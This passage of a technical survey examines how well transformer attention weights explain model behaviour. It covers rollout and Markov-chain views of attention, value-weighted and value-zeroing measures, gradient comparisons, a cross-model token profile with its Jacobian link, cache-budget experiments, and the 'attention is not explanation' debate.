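The second eigenvalue loses its meaning too. A causal attention matrix has only zeros above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. The second-largest is the largest weight that any token after the first gives to itself. A head in which one comma attends to itself with weight 0.9 would appear to have strong metastable structure, although it groups no tokens together. The chain also can't move back and forth within a phrase, as it can between a pair of image patches, because it never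 moves to a later token. Once it reaches the first token of the phrase, it stays in the phrase only as long as that token attends to itself.

Rollout drifts in the same direction, as the 12-layer row of the example shows, and attention sinks speed up the drift. If 60 percent of every token's attention goes to the first token in each of 32 layers, rollout attributes at least 99.998 percent of every later position's content to the first token.

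Abnar and Zuidema foresaw the bias toward early tokens. They propose normalising for how much of the text each position can see before applying rollout or flow to a causal model, but they give no formula and tested only models without a mask. For matrices without a unique steady state, Erel and colleagues recommend PageRank's own remedy, which is to let the chain jump to a random token now and then:

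A′[t,s] = α A[t,s] + (1 − α)/n

This makes the steady state unique and gives every token a positive score, but it doesn't remove the effect of position. With even causal attention over three tokens and α = 0.85, the scores are 0.81, 0.12 and 0.07. Dividing each score by the one even attention would produce, as with column sums, brings all three to 1. The same division would work for rollout, but it would have the same weakness where the expected score is tiny.

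Deleting the first token and rescaling the rows doesn't help, because the second token then attends only to itself and becomes the new end of the chain. A better option, from the standard theory of Markov chains, is to keep the first token as an exit and count how often the chain visits every other token before leaving. These counts depend on the text, though they also need a correction for position. Dropping the mask, as Chari and Van Durme do, would let the chain move in both directions, but the attention weights would then be hypothetical. Neither paper's experiments include these repairs, so the results don't show how well they work in language models.

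### Groups in attention and groups in vector space

Tokens can also form groups by having similar vectors. Physicists and mathematicians have studied how the two kinds of group relate in simplified transformers. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, use a model with a single head and no learned matrices, causal mask or feed-forward layers. Each token attends more to tokens whose vectors are similar to its own, and then moves toward the average of what it attends to.

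In this model, groups of identical vectors stop attending to one another if they point in sufficiently different directions. Let Δ be 1 minus the cosine similarity between a group and the others, n the size of the group, N the number of tokens, d the length of the vectors and β the sharpness of the softmax. If all other tokens are equally far away, the share of attention that leaves the group is

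(N − n) e^(−β√d·Δ) / [ (n − 1) + (N − n) e^(−β√d·Δ) ]

For a pair among 1,024 tokens, with d = 1,024 and β = 1, 0.01 percent of the attention leaves the pair when Δ is 0.5, compared with 98 percent when Δ is 0.1. Groups that keep nearly all their attention can last a very long time before they merge, and their lifetime grows exponentially with Δ. They are metastable in the same sense as Erel and colleagues' chains, but here the vectors actually move from layer to layer.

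The pattern of attention doesn't determine the geometry of the token vectors. Many small groups can concentrate attention to the same degree whether their vectors point in all directions or lie within a narrow cone. If all tokens have the same vector, they form one perfect group in vector space, yet each spreads its attention evenly over the rest.

Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention*, measured the mismatch between geometric and attention groups in a variant of self-attention in which tokens move away from what they attend to. They joined tokens into geometric groups if their cosine similarity was at least 0.999, and into attention groups if either gave the other a weight of at least 0.01. In one state of 128 tokens, they counted 33 geometric groups and 25 attention groups. Both methods found the same 21 tight groups. The attention rule joined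 the remaining 12 tokens into four groups of three, but their cosine similarities were only 0.981 to 0.984, so the geometric rule counted each as its own group.

A looser geometric cutoff would join those triples, so this difference comes partly from the choice of thresholds. The rules disagree more fundamentally when the vectors are identical. With 128 identical tokens, the geometric rule puts them all in one group, but the attention rule leaves all 128 isolated because each gives every other a weight of only 1/127, or about 0.008.

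The link between having similar vectors and attending to each other is even weaker in trained models, because queries and keys come from different learned matrices. Two tokens with the same vector have the same query, so apart from the effects of position they attend to the same targets, but they need not attend to each other. Similar vectors should therefore produce similar rows in the attention matrix, as in Mareček and Rosa's balustrades, rather than blocks of mutual attention. Attention can also make vectors more similar, as when tokens attend to an earlier sink and receive the same tag from it.

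With a causal mask, the value matrix can determine the final grouping of tokens almost regardless of the attention pattern. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* that, in an idealised model of unlimited depth, the token vectors converge to two groups pointing in opposite directions along the value matrix's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The result holds for any query and key matrices and almost any starting vectors. The proof assumes that the value matrix is symmetric, has the same eigenvectors at every depth, and has a positive largest eigenvalue. The result generally fails if the largest eigenvalue is not positive.

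The first token attends only to itself, so repeated multiplication by the value matrix turns its vector toward the direction that grows fastest. The later tokens follow one by one, and the vectors end up in two groups that differ only in sign. A Markov chain on the same model's attention would instead have a single endpoint, the first token.

### Looking for clusters in trained models

*Part 1*, the opening post of a series on the forum LessWrong, tests related theory on four sizes of GPT-2, two of ALBERT and one of BERT. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it is the closest to the idealised models. The post scales every token's vector to length one and tracks how similar the vectors are to each other from layer to layer. In every model, vectors became more alike with depth. On long prompts in GPT-2 small, 87 to 97 percent of token pairs reached a similarity above 0.9, while ALBERT-xlarge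 stayed below 30 percent even after 48 layers.

These percentages show that the vectors align, but not that they form several groups. If there were two equal groups pointing in different directions, only about half of all pairs would be above 0.9, so 97 percent means that nearly all the vectors point the same way. One large component shared by all tokens could produce this.

A clustering algorithm gives better evidence of separate groups. As ALBERT-base processed a Wikipedia paragraph through 48 layers, the algorithm tracked about 287 clusters. They lasted about 5 layers on average and 27 at most, and there were 57 mergers. The algorithm accepts clusters of just two tokens, so many of them may be small. The post reports at the start that an untrained model formed no clusters, but at the end it lists the results of that control as pending. The post also measured a quantity that can only rise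 if attention only pulls tokens together. It fell at some layer in every model, so real models evidently push some tokens apart as well.

It is still unclear whether attention follows these clusters. The post treats each attention matrix as a graph, after rescaling it so that columns as well as rows sum to one, and measures how close the graph is to falling into separate pieces. The next planned step is to check whether layers with more divided attention also have more geometric clusters, but the post gives no correlation yet. In GPT-2, every head seemed to divide the tokens on every prompt, but the post withholds this result because the causal mask alone can make a graph look divided. Two proposed controls, subtracting the value for even causal attention and imposing an artificial mask on BERT, have not been run.

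Even a strong correlation between how divided attention is and the number of vector clusters would not show that attention and the vectors group the same tokens together. Attention could split a sentence into its clauses while the vectors split it into nouns and function words, and the two measures could still rise and fall together.

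## How attention mass compares with value norms, gradients and other measures

Accumulated attention mass does not account for the size of the value vectors that the weights multiply. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. A heat map of the weights would show the 0.8 token eight times as brightly, although it contributes less than half as much. Several proposed measures cover more of the computation and, in most tests, track the model's behaviour better than raw weights do.

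### Weighting attention by the size of the value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed value-weighted attention, measuring the size of each contribution by its length, or norm:

c[t,s] = A[t,s] · ‖W_O v[s]‖

The length doesn't depend on the attending token t. Within one head, a token's value-weighted mass is therefore its ordinary mass multiplied by a single number:

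Σ A[t,s] ‖W_O v[s]‖ = M[s] · ‖W_O v[s]‖, with both sums running over all positions t from s to n

The correction can change how the tokens rank, and when an analyst sums several heads, it gives more influence to heads that write long vectors.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, using the same Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. Vector lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the head where they varied most. Tokens with large attention weights often had short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Special tokens and punctuation therefore contributed little despite their high weights, which supports Clark and colleagues' view that a head attending to the separator is doing nothing.

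Frequent words also had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with its vector length, but only at 0.06 with the attention it received. BERT evidently reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter value vectors rather than less attention. A rare name can therefore stand out in a value-weighted map even if attention is spread evenly over the sentence.

In a German-to-English translation model, value-weighted attention also matched source words to their translations more accurately than raw weights did. But adding up vector lengths, like adding up weights, doesn't show when contributions cancel each other out.

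### Adding the residual stream

To measure how much attention adds to the residual stream, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split each position's new vector into a part from its own old vector and a part from all other positions. They then computed a context-mixing ratio:

r = ‖part from other positions‖ / (‖part from other positions‖ + ‖part from its own position‖)

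The table shows the average ratio in percent for two models, depending on how much of the computation it includes.

| Included in the ratio | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Value-weighted attention | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights and an equal share for the residual stream | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Value-weighted attention and the actual residual stream | 22.3 | 19.6 |
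| The same, after layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Rollout relies on the assumption in the third row, which overstates the mixing in these models by a factor of more than two. The vectors in the residual stream are much longer than those attention adds, and normalisation reduces attention's share a little further. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this is why other researchers could replace many learned attention patterns with uniform ones and lose little performance.

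A small amount of mixing in each layer can still add up. If each of BERT's 12 layers kept 81 percent of a position's old vector, only about 8 percent would pass through all of them unmixed. This is a rough estimate, because vector lengths are not true proportions. The low mixing ratio may also be partly specific to BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained mostly to reproduce words they can already see. Predicting the next word depends less on preserving the current one.

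### Removing one value vector

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that the mixing ratio treats the residual stream as the token's own content, although from the second layer on it already contains context. The paper proposes value zeroing, a small ablation inside a single layer. It sets the value vector of token s to zero in every head, leaves all queries, keys and attention weights unchanged, and recomputes the layer's output at token t, including the feed-forward part. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original:

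C[t,s] = 1 − cos(output[t] without the value of s, output[t])

Value zeroing removes a token's content without changing the layer's attention weights. Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change those weights, which would mix the effect of losing its content with the effect of attention moving elsewhere.

The paper tests the method on sentences where one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose between "do" and "does", and only "pictures" determines which is correct. Raw attention from the masked position identified these cue words less well than random scores did, probably because so much of it goes to special tokens. Value-weighted attention did much better, and value zeroing did best.

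Two further tests don't depend on what a person considers the right word. The first trained a simple classifier on each layer's vector at the masked position to tell singular from plural, then checked whether the classifier did better in layers where a score gave the cue word more weight. The second replaced each word with an "unknown" token and compared the drop in the correct answer's probability with the word's scores, combined across layers using rollout. The table gives the rank correlations, first for the original BERT and then for a version trained further on the task.

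| Score | With the classifier's success by layer | With the effect of replacing a word |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10, 0.08 | −0.10, −0.07 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.19, 0.14 |
| Value-weighted attention with residual and normalisation | 0.12, 0.17 | −0.08, −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.26, 0.31 |

Adding the residual stream and normalisation cancelled the gain from value weighting, so including more of the layer doesn't always improve the score. Only value zeroing, which includes the feed-forward part, did better than simple value weighting. The first column covers only 12 layers, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.65 could be chance. The second somewhat favours value zeroing because both the score and the test remove something, but its correlation is still low. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested only models that attend in both directions.

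### Attention and gradients

A gradient measures how strongly an output responds to a tiny change in an input. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, computed the gradient of each BERT head's output with respect to every token, took its length, and divided each length by the total so the shares added up to one. They did this for 1,800 texts of up to 64 tokens, once for the vectors entering the head's layer and once for the original input tokens.

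For the vectors entering the layer, gradients and attention weights agreed closely, with a correlation above 0.85 in 90 percent of heads. The formula for attention nearly guarantees this. If the weights stay fixed, a small change to the vector at token s reaches the head's output at token t multiplied by A[t,s] and by a matrix that is the same for every token, so each token's share of the gradient equals its attention weight. The two measures differ only because changing a vector also changes the weights.

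The correlation for the original input tokens fell below 0.5 in most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four. This is the mixing that rollout tries to correct for, measured here with the feed-forward layers included. Vertical stripes and diagonals in the attention maps mostly disappeared when Pascual and colleagues traced them back to the input. Blocks, where tokens attend to others in the same segment, remained visible up to about layer 4. The early layers therefore seem to gather context mainly from within a segment, and gradients support the grouping seen in attention. But BERT's separator tokens mark these segments, so the result doesn't show that BERT finds phrases or sentences without a marker.

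Pascual and colleagues conclude from gradients that the separator stores general context, which heads collect by attending to it, while value-weighted attention shows that it contributes very little. These findings can both be true. Gradient shares always sum to one, so they show where an output comes from even when the output is tiny. They also measure sensitivity to a change, which can be high for a token whose current value is close to zero.

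Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, developed a measure for causal language models that is based on the prediction itself. They split the model's final vector into one part for each input token and a remainder:

1. Start with each input token's vector as a separate part.
2. In every attention layer, mix the parts using the model's actual attention weights.
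3. In every feed-forward layer, replace the curved activation function with its tangent line at the value the model computed.
4. At the end, subtract one token's part and measure how much the log probability of the next word falls.

Every step is linear, so the parts add up exactly to the model's real output. In a small OPT model, the resulting importance scores correlated only weakly with attention weights, most strongly in layer 1. They correlated somewhat better with gradient lengths. Oh and Schuler point out that gradients are a weak measure when a model is almost certain of the next word, because the gradient of its log probability is then close to zero for every token in the context, including the ones that made it certain.

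Their own measure is limited in a different way, because it takes the attention weights as given and so gives a token no credit for directing attention to another token. By this measure, the most important context words were those that often occur with the predicted word, ahead of words linked to it by grammar or by referring to the same thing. Apparent sensitivity to a phrase may therefore often be a learned association between two words.

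### Different weights with the same output

Different attention weights can also produce exactly the same output. Suppose a head's values are single numbers and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token gets the most attention in the first case and the least in the second, but later layers receive the same output from the head in both cases.

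Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that different attention weights can produce the same output whenever a text is long enough compared with the size of the value vectors. If the value vectors have d_v entries, keeping the output the same imposes at most d_v conditions on the weights, and requiring the weights to sum to one adds another. A row of t weights can therefore change in at least t − d_v − 1 independent directions. For the last token of a 1,000-token text, with 64-entry value vectors, that is at least 935 directions. The softmax gives every token a positive weight, so small enough changes in these directions keep all the weights positive.

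Brunner and colleagues then removed the component of each row that has no effect on the output and called the rest effective attention. In BERT, it equals raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverges from it as texts get longer. The high attention to the separator in the middle layers disappears in effective attention, which agrees with the value norms. But effective attention can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative that removes the ambiguity while keeping the weights a probability distribution.

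*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof lets the weights take any value, although a model has to compute them from queries and keys. Under this constraint, whether the output determines the weights depends strongly on the dimension of the key vectors. A given model may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights.

A model has only one set of attention weights for a given text, so the result doesn't make attention maps arbitrary. But attention mass can differ without changing the output. The result also raises the question of whether separately trained models end up with similar attention weights when so many others would work equally well.

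### A profile that 67 models share

Individual heads generally don't correspond across models, but the total attention to each token does. Maiorca and colleagues showed this in October 2026, using the marginal attention introduced above with value weights added. For head h and token s, it is

m_h[s] = (1/n) · Σ A_h[t,s] ‖W_O v[s]‖, with the sum running over all positions t from s to n

The value vector and output matrix belong to head h. Summing this quantity over all heads and dividing by the document's total gives each token's share. The list of shares is the model's token profile for that document.

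The 67 models came from 38 families and had between 0.27 and 117 billion parameters. Because the models split text into tokens differently, Maiorca and colleagues assigned each token's share to every character it covers and compared them character by character. They converted the shares to ranks, subtracted the positional averages, and correlated what was left. The table shows the average correlations over 850 documents from 17 kinds of text.

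| Profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One model and the average of the other 66 | 0.87 |
| Any two models | 0.76 |
| Two models from different labs, with different training data | 0.76 |
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.97 |
| One of ten Pythia-410M models and the average of the other nine, which differ only in random seed | 0.94 |
| One model and the average of the others on a different document | 0.02 |

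Even retraining the same model changes the profile slightly, so the fifth row is a better upper limit for the first than 1. Compared with that limit, 0.87 is very high for models that share neither data nor design. The last row rules out a shape common to all documents as the explanation.

Punctuation doesn't explain the agreement either. When Maiorca and colleagues left punctuation out of the comparison, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.867 to 0.871, and when they also left out whitespace it was 0.873. The punctuation was still in the models' input, so it may still have influenced the other tokens. On punctuation alone the correlation was 0.865, so the same commas and full stops tend to receive more attention across models. Without the value weights, the correlation was similar, at 0.861.

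Models acquire this profile in training. Maiorca and colleagues compared Pythia-410M at 28 points in its training with four finished models from other families. Agreement was near zero until Pythia predicted text better than simple statistics of token pairs, then rose quickly. It had nearly levelled off by step 8,000 of 143,000 and ended at 0.84.

### What the profile says about phrases

Maiorca and colleagues tried to predict the shared profile from properties of individual words in 550 English documents. They used five groups of properties: position, surface form (such as length and capital letters), frequency, predictability, and grammatical role. Grammatical role included a word's part of speech, its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, and the number of words that depend on it.

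All five groups together predicted the profile with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.88 for a single model's profile. Grammatical role was the best single predictor, and removing either it or predictability from the full set lowered the correlation most. Position predicted nothing, which confirms that the correction for position worked. Maiorca and colleagues write that the profile doesn't align strongly with syntax, by which they mean that grammar explains part of the shared pattern but not most of it.

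This test concerned single words, not spans. A noun might receive more attention than the article before it wherever it occurs, and that would appear in the regression as an effect of grammar even if no model grouped the two. Maiorca and colleagues did not test whether the profile changes at the edges of phrases or stays level within them.

Another of their controls suggests that much of the agreement doesn't require phrases. Among Pythia models, using unweighted attention, agreement was 0.83 on real text and 0.72 after they shuffled the words. Shuffling destroys nearly all phrases and sentences but keeps the words, so most of the agreement probably comes from which words a document contains and how often they recur. The drop of 0.11 could come from losing word order, which breaks up phrases but also makes the text less predictable.

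Assigning shares to characters also creates flat stretches in the profile, because all the letters of a one-token word get the same value. Long words also count for more in the correlation than short ones. The study therefore gives strong evidence that models direct attention to much the same words, but no evidence that they divide a text into the same phrases.

### From attention to the Jacobian

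To explain the agreement, Maiorca and colleagues compared the profile with the model's input-output Jacobian. This is the full table of gradients from every input to every output. For an input token s and a later position t, it contains a block of numbers describing how each possible next word's score at t would respond to a tiny change in each entry of the vector for s. They measured the size of each block by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, ‖J[t,s]‖. A token's marginal influence is its share of the total:

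j[s] = Σ ‖J[t,s]‖ / (sum of all blocks), with the first sum running over all positions t from s to n

Marginal influence resembles a column sum of attention, but it covers every layer and every route through the model, including the feed-forward parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it correlated with the value-weighted attention profile at 0.64 on average over 85 documents, after the same correction for position. The correlation fell to 0.53 without value weights and to 0.02 with the profile of a different document. Tracking the whole model's sensitivity this well is a substantial result for such a simple summary of attention, but it comes from one small model.

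A single attention layer shows why the two should be related. Head h adds the vector A_h[t,s] W_h x[s] to position t, where x[s] is the vector at s and W_h combines the head's value and output matrices. If the attention weights stay fixed, the head's part of the Jacobian block is just A_h[t,s] W_h. Applying that part to x[s] gives a vector of length

A_h[t,s] · ‖W_h x[s]‖

which is exactly the value-weighted attention from t to s. The attention profile adds up these lengths over the heads, while marginal influence first adds the heads' blocks and then measures the size of the sum.

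The two agree, up to a constant factor, if the heads do not systematically cancel one another and the matrix W_h neither stretches nor shrinks x[s] unusually. Maiorca and colleagues checked the first condition in four finished models and found that the heads' combined block was at most 17 percent smaller than it would be if the heads wrote in unrelated directions. Attention sinks violate the second condition because their value vectors are close to zero, but the rank correlation limits their effect.

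With several layers, the Jacobian also includes indirect paths, such as from "Paris" to a comma and from the comma to a verb. The argument still holds here if every token passes on about the same total attention, which Maiorca and colleagues acknowledge is impossible under a causal mask. They argue that the resulting errors mostly depend on position and that indirect paths tend to be weak, but this argument is heuristic, so the evidence that the approximation works is the correlation of 0.64.

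The shared attention profile also correlates with marginal influence in models that have no attention. The correlation was 0.42 to 0.47 for four Mamba models, which use a running state instead, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which uses attention. This suggests that the profile reflects which words matter for predicting the rest of the text, and that attention is only one way for a model to use them.

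### What the theorem proves

If similar predictions force two models to have similar Jacobians, the agreement in attention becomes less surprising. Maiorca and colleagues prove a version of this in four steps:

1. Move the vector of one input token a small distance r in some direction. Each model's output changes by r times its Jacobian in that direction, with an error of at most Mr²/2, where M limits how fast the Jacobian itself can change.
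2. Suppose the two models' outputs differ by at most δ both before and after the move. Their changes can then differ by at most 2δ, so their Jacobians in that direction can differ by at most 2δ/r + Mr.
3. Choose the r that makes this limit smallest, which gives 2√(2Mδ). With M = 1 and δ = 0.005, for example, the best r is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2.
4. Add up the blocks to get marginal influence. This requires two more assumptions. Each prediction must depend at least somewhat on the most recent token, so that the total is never close to zero, and dependence on earlier tokens must fade with distance, so that many small differences far back can't add up to a large one.

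The conclusion is that two sufficiently smooth models with sufficiently similar outputs have nearly the same marginal influence, however long the text is.

Attention doesn't appear in the theorem, so the theorem's relevance to the shared profile depends on the measured link between influence and attention, which Maiorca and colleagues say they have not proved. Attention profiles agreed more across 16 models (0.86) than estimates of influence did (0.77). If attention were shared only because influence is, we would expect influence to agree more, though noise in the estimates could explain the difference.

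The theorem also assumes more than similar predictions on ordinary text. The two models' outputs must nearly match after any small change to a token's vector, and the changed vector usually corresponds to no word. The models must also share the same input vectors and the same list of possible next tokens, whereas most of the 67 models have their own.

It is also not known how tight the limit is for real models. Maiorca and colleagues measured each assumption on samples but did not establish the constants the theorem needs. Dependence on earlier tokens does fade, but slowly, and between a fifth and a third of it is on tokens more than 512 positions back. The slower it fades, the more similar the models' outputs must be before the theorem guarantees anything useful.

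The theorem's main prediction held in a limited test. Among 26 pairs of models with the same tokenizer, pairs with more similar outputs had more similar influence, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between output difference and agreement in influence. For attention, the relationship appeared only within each tokenizer group. All but one of the pairs came from the Pythia or Qwen2.5 families, so models close in size may simply resemble each other in every respect.

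### A stable profile that keeps the wrong things

Summing the same table of marginal attention over tokens instead of heads gives each head's share of the model's total. The shares in this head profile differ only because of the value weights. Without them, every head would have the same total, since each row of its attention matrix sums to one. The profile therefore doesn't show which heads attend more. A head's share is large if it attends to tokens with long value vectors and small if most of its attention goes to a sink.

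The token profile varies with the text, but the head profile is characteristic of the model. A model's head profile on one document correlated at 0.95 with its average over 169 other documents. Heads in different models have no natural counterparts, so Maiorca and colleagues compared models by how the shares are distributed over ten levels of depth. The correlation was 0.99 for a base model and a version derived from it, but only 0.37 for models with different architectures. These figures use the average value length in each layer instead of each head's own, but an exact measure, the length of each head's output, gave similar results.

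A stable head profile could help save memory. If the same heads always need the most space in the cache of stored keys and values, an engineer can set each head's budget once and reuse it for every document. Maiorca and colleagues used 200 documents to compute the fixed budgets mentioned earlier, from normal reading and from repeating the text.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks, with the cache reduced to a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of its full size. All four methods used the same rule to choose tokens within a head, so only the budgets differ. The uncompressed model scored 95.4.

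| How the budget for each head is set | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each document (existing method) | 88.4 | 72.8 | 46.5 |
| Fixed, from repeating the text, by how many entries pass a common threshold | 95.0 | 91.8 | 73.3 |
| Fixed, from repeating the text, in proportion to attention | 94.8 | 91.9 | 73.1 |
| Fixed, from normal reading, in proportion to attention | 61.1 | 53.0 | 37.7 |

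The last two rows differ only in which queries supplied the attention, yet their scores differ by 34 to 39 points. The reading profile was reliable across documents. In Qwen3-8B, the profile from one document's normal reading correlated at 0.96 with the average of the others. But it was consistently wrong for setting budgets, and the budgets based on it had a slightly negative correlation with the best ones.

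A likely reason is that predicting the next word and retrieving a detail later rely on different heads. Much of the attention during reading goes to nearby tokens, as in Oskin's census, while repeating a document requires heads that can attend to the right place far back in the text. A head that does little during reading may be the only one that can later recover a name or number.

Maiorca and colleagues also tested whether the shared token profile helps choose what each head keeps. They used the attention of a 0.5-billion-parameter model to adjust the larger models' token scores, and left the budgets from repeating the text unchanged. On RULER texts of about 4,000 tokens, this improved 13 of 15 results, by up to 6 points. On LongBench, it lowered six of eight results, by up to 3.4 points, and improved only one. The models do agree, but their agreement doesn't reliably identify the tokens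 a later question will need.

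## Whether attention mass explains what the model does

Attention mass can track a model's overall sensitivity, as it does in the comparison with the Jacobian, and still be the wrong explanation for a particular prediction. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions at all. The dispute began with small text classifiers that had a single attention layer. More recent studies test language models by removing tokens, weights or heads and measuring what changes.

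### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) proposes two conditions that attention should meet if it explains predictions faithfully. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

They mainly tested classifiers built on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. It gives each word s a vector h[s] that can contain information from the whole text. One attention layer mixes these vectors, and the classifier computes its answer from the mixture:

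ŷ = σ(θ · Σ α[s] h[s]), with the sum running over all words s

Here α[s] is the attention weight of word s, θ is a learned vector, and σ turns the result into a probability.

For the first condition, Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Spearman's. On IMDb film reviews, attention correlated at 0.37 with gradients and at about 0.30 with deletion. Across all datasets, its correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Gradients and deletion correlated more strongly with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

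For the second condition, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained classifier and left everything else as it was. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting the attended words as its cause is misleading.

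### Could a model have learned those weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the second test. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but no model produced the altered weights. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so it would be surprising if the search could not reproduce a single number by adjusting 179 weights. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, attention offers one of several possible explanations, and the existence of others doesn't refute it.

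They also proposed fairer tests. The simplest is to train the classifier with its attention fixed at equal weights. On two sets of news articles, this lowered the F1 score by less than one point. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so changing the weights on these datasets can't show much.

Another test retrains the classifier from eight random starting points to see how much its attention weights vary without deliberate alteration. They hardly varied on the short film reviews of SST. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, they varied a lot for patients without the diagnosis, which makes the deliberately altered weights less remarkable. But this variation could equally count against attention as an explanation, since retraining the same classifier can change the apparent reasons for its decisions.

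Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversarial classifier to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. It had to do this for every text with a single set of parameters. Its attention weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

They tested whether the weights were useful by giving them to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. The table shows F1 scores in percent. The anemia task is to tell chronic from acute cases in hospital records.

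| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 77.5 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 90.2 |
| LSTM, even weights | 70.6 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 87.9 |
| Simple model, even weights | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Simple model, weights from the LSTM | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

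The simple model did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights do identify informative words. The adversary's weights were much worse on three datasets and just as good on the fourth. These results are convincing evidence against the claim that attention weights are arbitrary. They don't establish that the weights are faithful, because a word can be informative about the label even if the LSTM didn't use it.

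The tests cover only binary classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not make their attention differ. Attention may be less flexible in those tasks, or the training method may not suit them.

### Removing weights in order of size

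Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also from 2019, used no artificial weights. They took trained text classifiers, set attention weights to zero from largest to smallest, and counted how many they had to remove before the decision changed. If the largest weights mark what the decision depends on, this order should change it soonest, but removing weights in an order based on gradients often changed it sooner. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of this literature by Kadem and Zheng (2026), likewise reports that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect.

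These results only partly carry over to today's models. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste", so attention to either word can bring in information from the other. When Jain and Wallace removed this mixing by using an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Transformers have the same problem above their first layer, where Abnar and Zuidema found that raw attention weights no longer predicted importance.

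The finding that shuffled weights barely matter is less likely to carry over to language models. Those classifiers had one attention layer and computed one probability from it. A language model passes the output of hundreds of heads through many further layers and chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so errors can build up.

### Keeping only the most attended tokens

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, tested this on nine language models. For every query in every head and layer, they kept the N largest attention weights unchanged and set the rest to zero, without retraining. They looked for the smallest N at which the model's prediction loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) rose by no more than a set percentage.

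The table shows the results for 50 web texts of 1,024 tokens. The third column of numbers ranks tokens by value-weighted attention. In the last column, the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one.

| Model | 1% loss | 5% loss | 5%, value-weighted | 5%, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60 | 16 | 16 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61 | 18 | 17 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 33 | 31 | 15 |
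| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99 | 39 | 41 | – |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 105 | 32 | 31 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 191 | 85 | 60 | – |
| Gemma-7B | 283 | 226 | 227 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | 12 | 11 | – |

If a model's loss is 2.5, a 5 percent rise lowers the probability of the correct token by about 12 percent. Most of the models therefore predict almost as well when each head attends to a few dozen tokens instead of up to a thousand. Limiting the heads to random sets of the same size raised the loss far more. Value weighting made a clear difference only in Llama-2-7B.

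This is good evidence that attention weights matter in a language model, but part of the result follows from the arithmetic. The weights multiply the values, so keeping the largest weights usually preserves most of a head's output. The experiment also lets every head choose different tokens for every query. The choices of all the heads together could cover the entire text, so the experiment doesn't identify 16 tokens that the model as a whole relies on. It tests individual rows of the attention matrix, whereas accumulated mass is the sum of each column.

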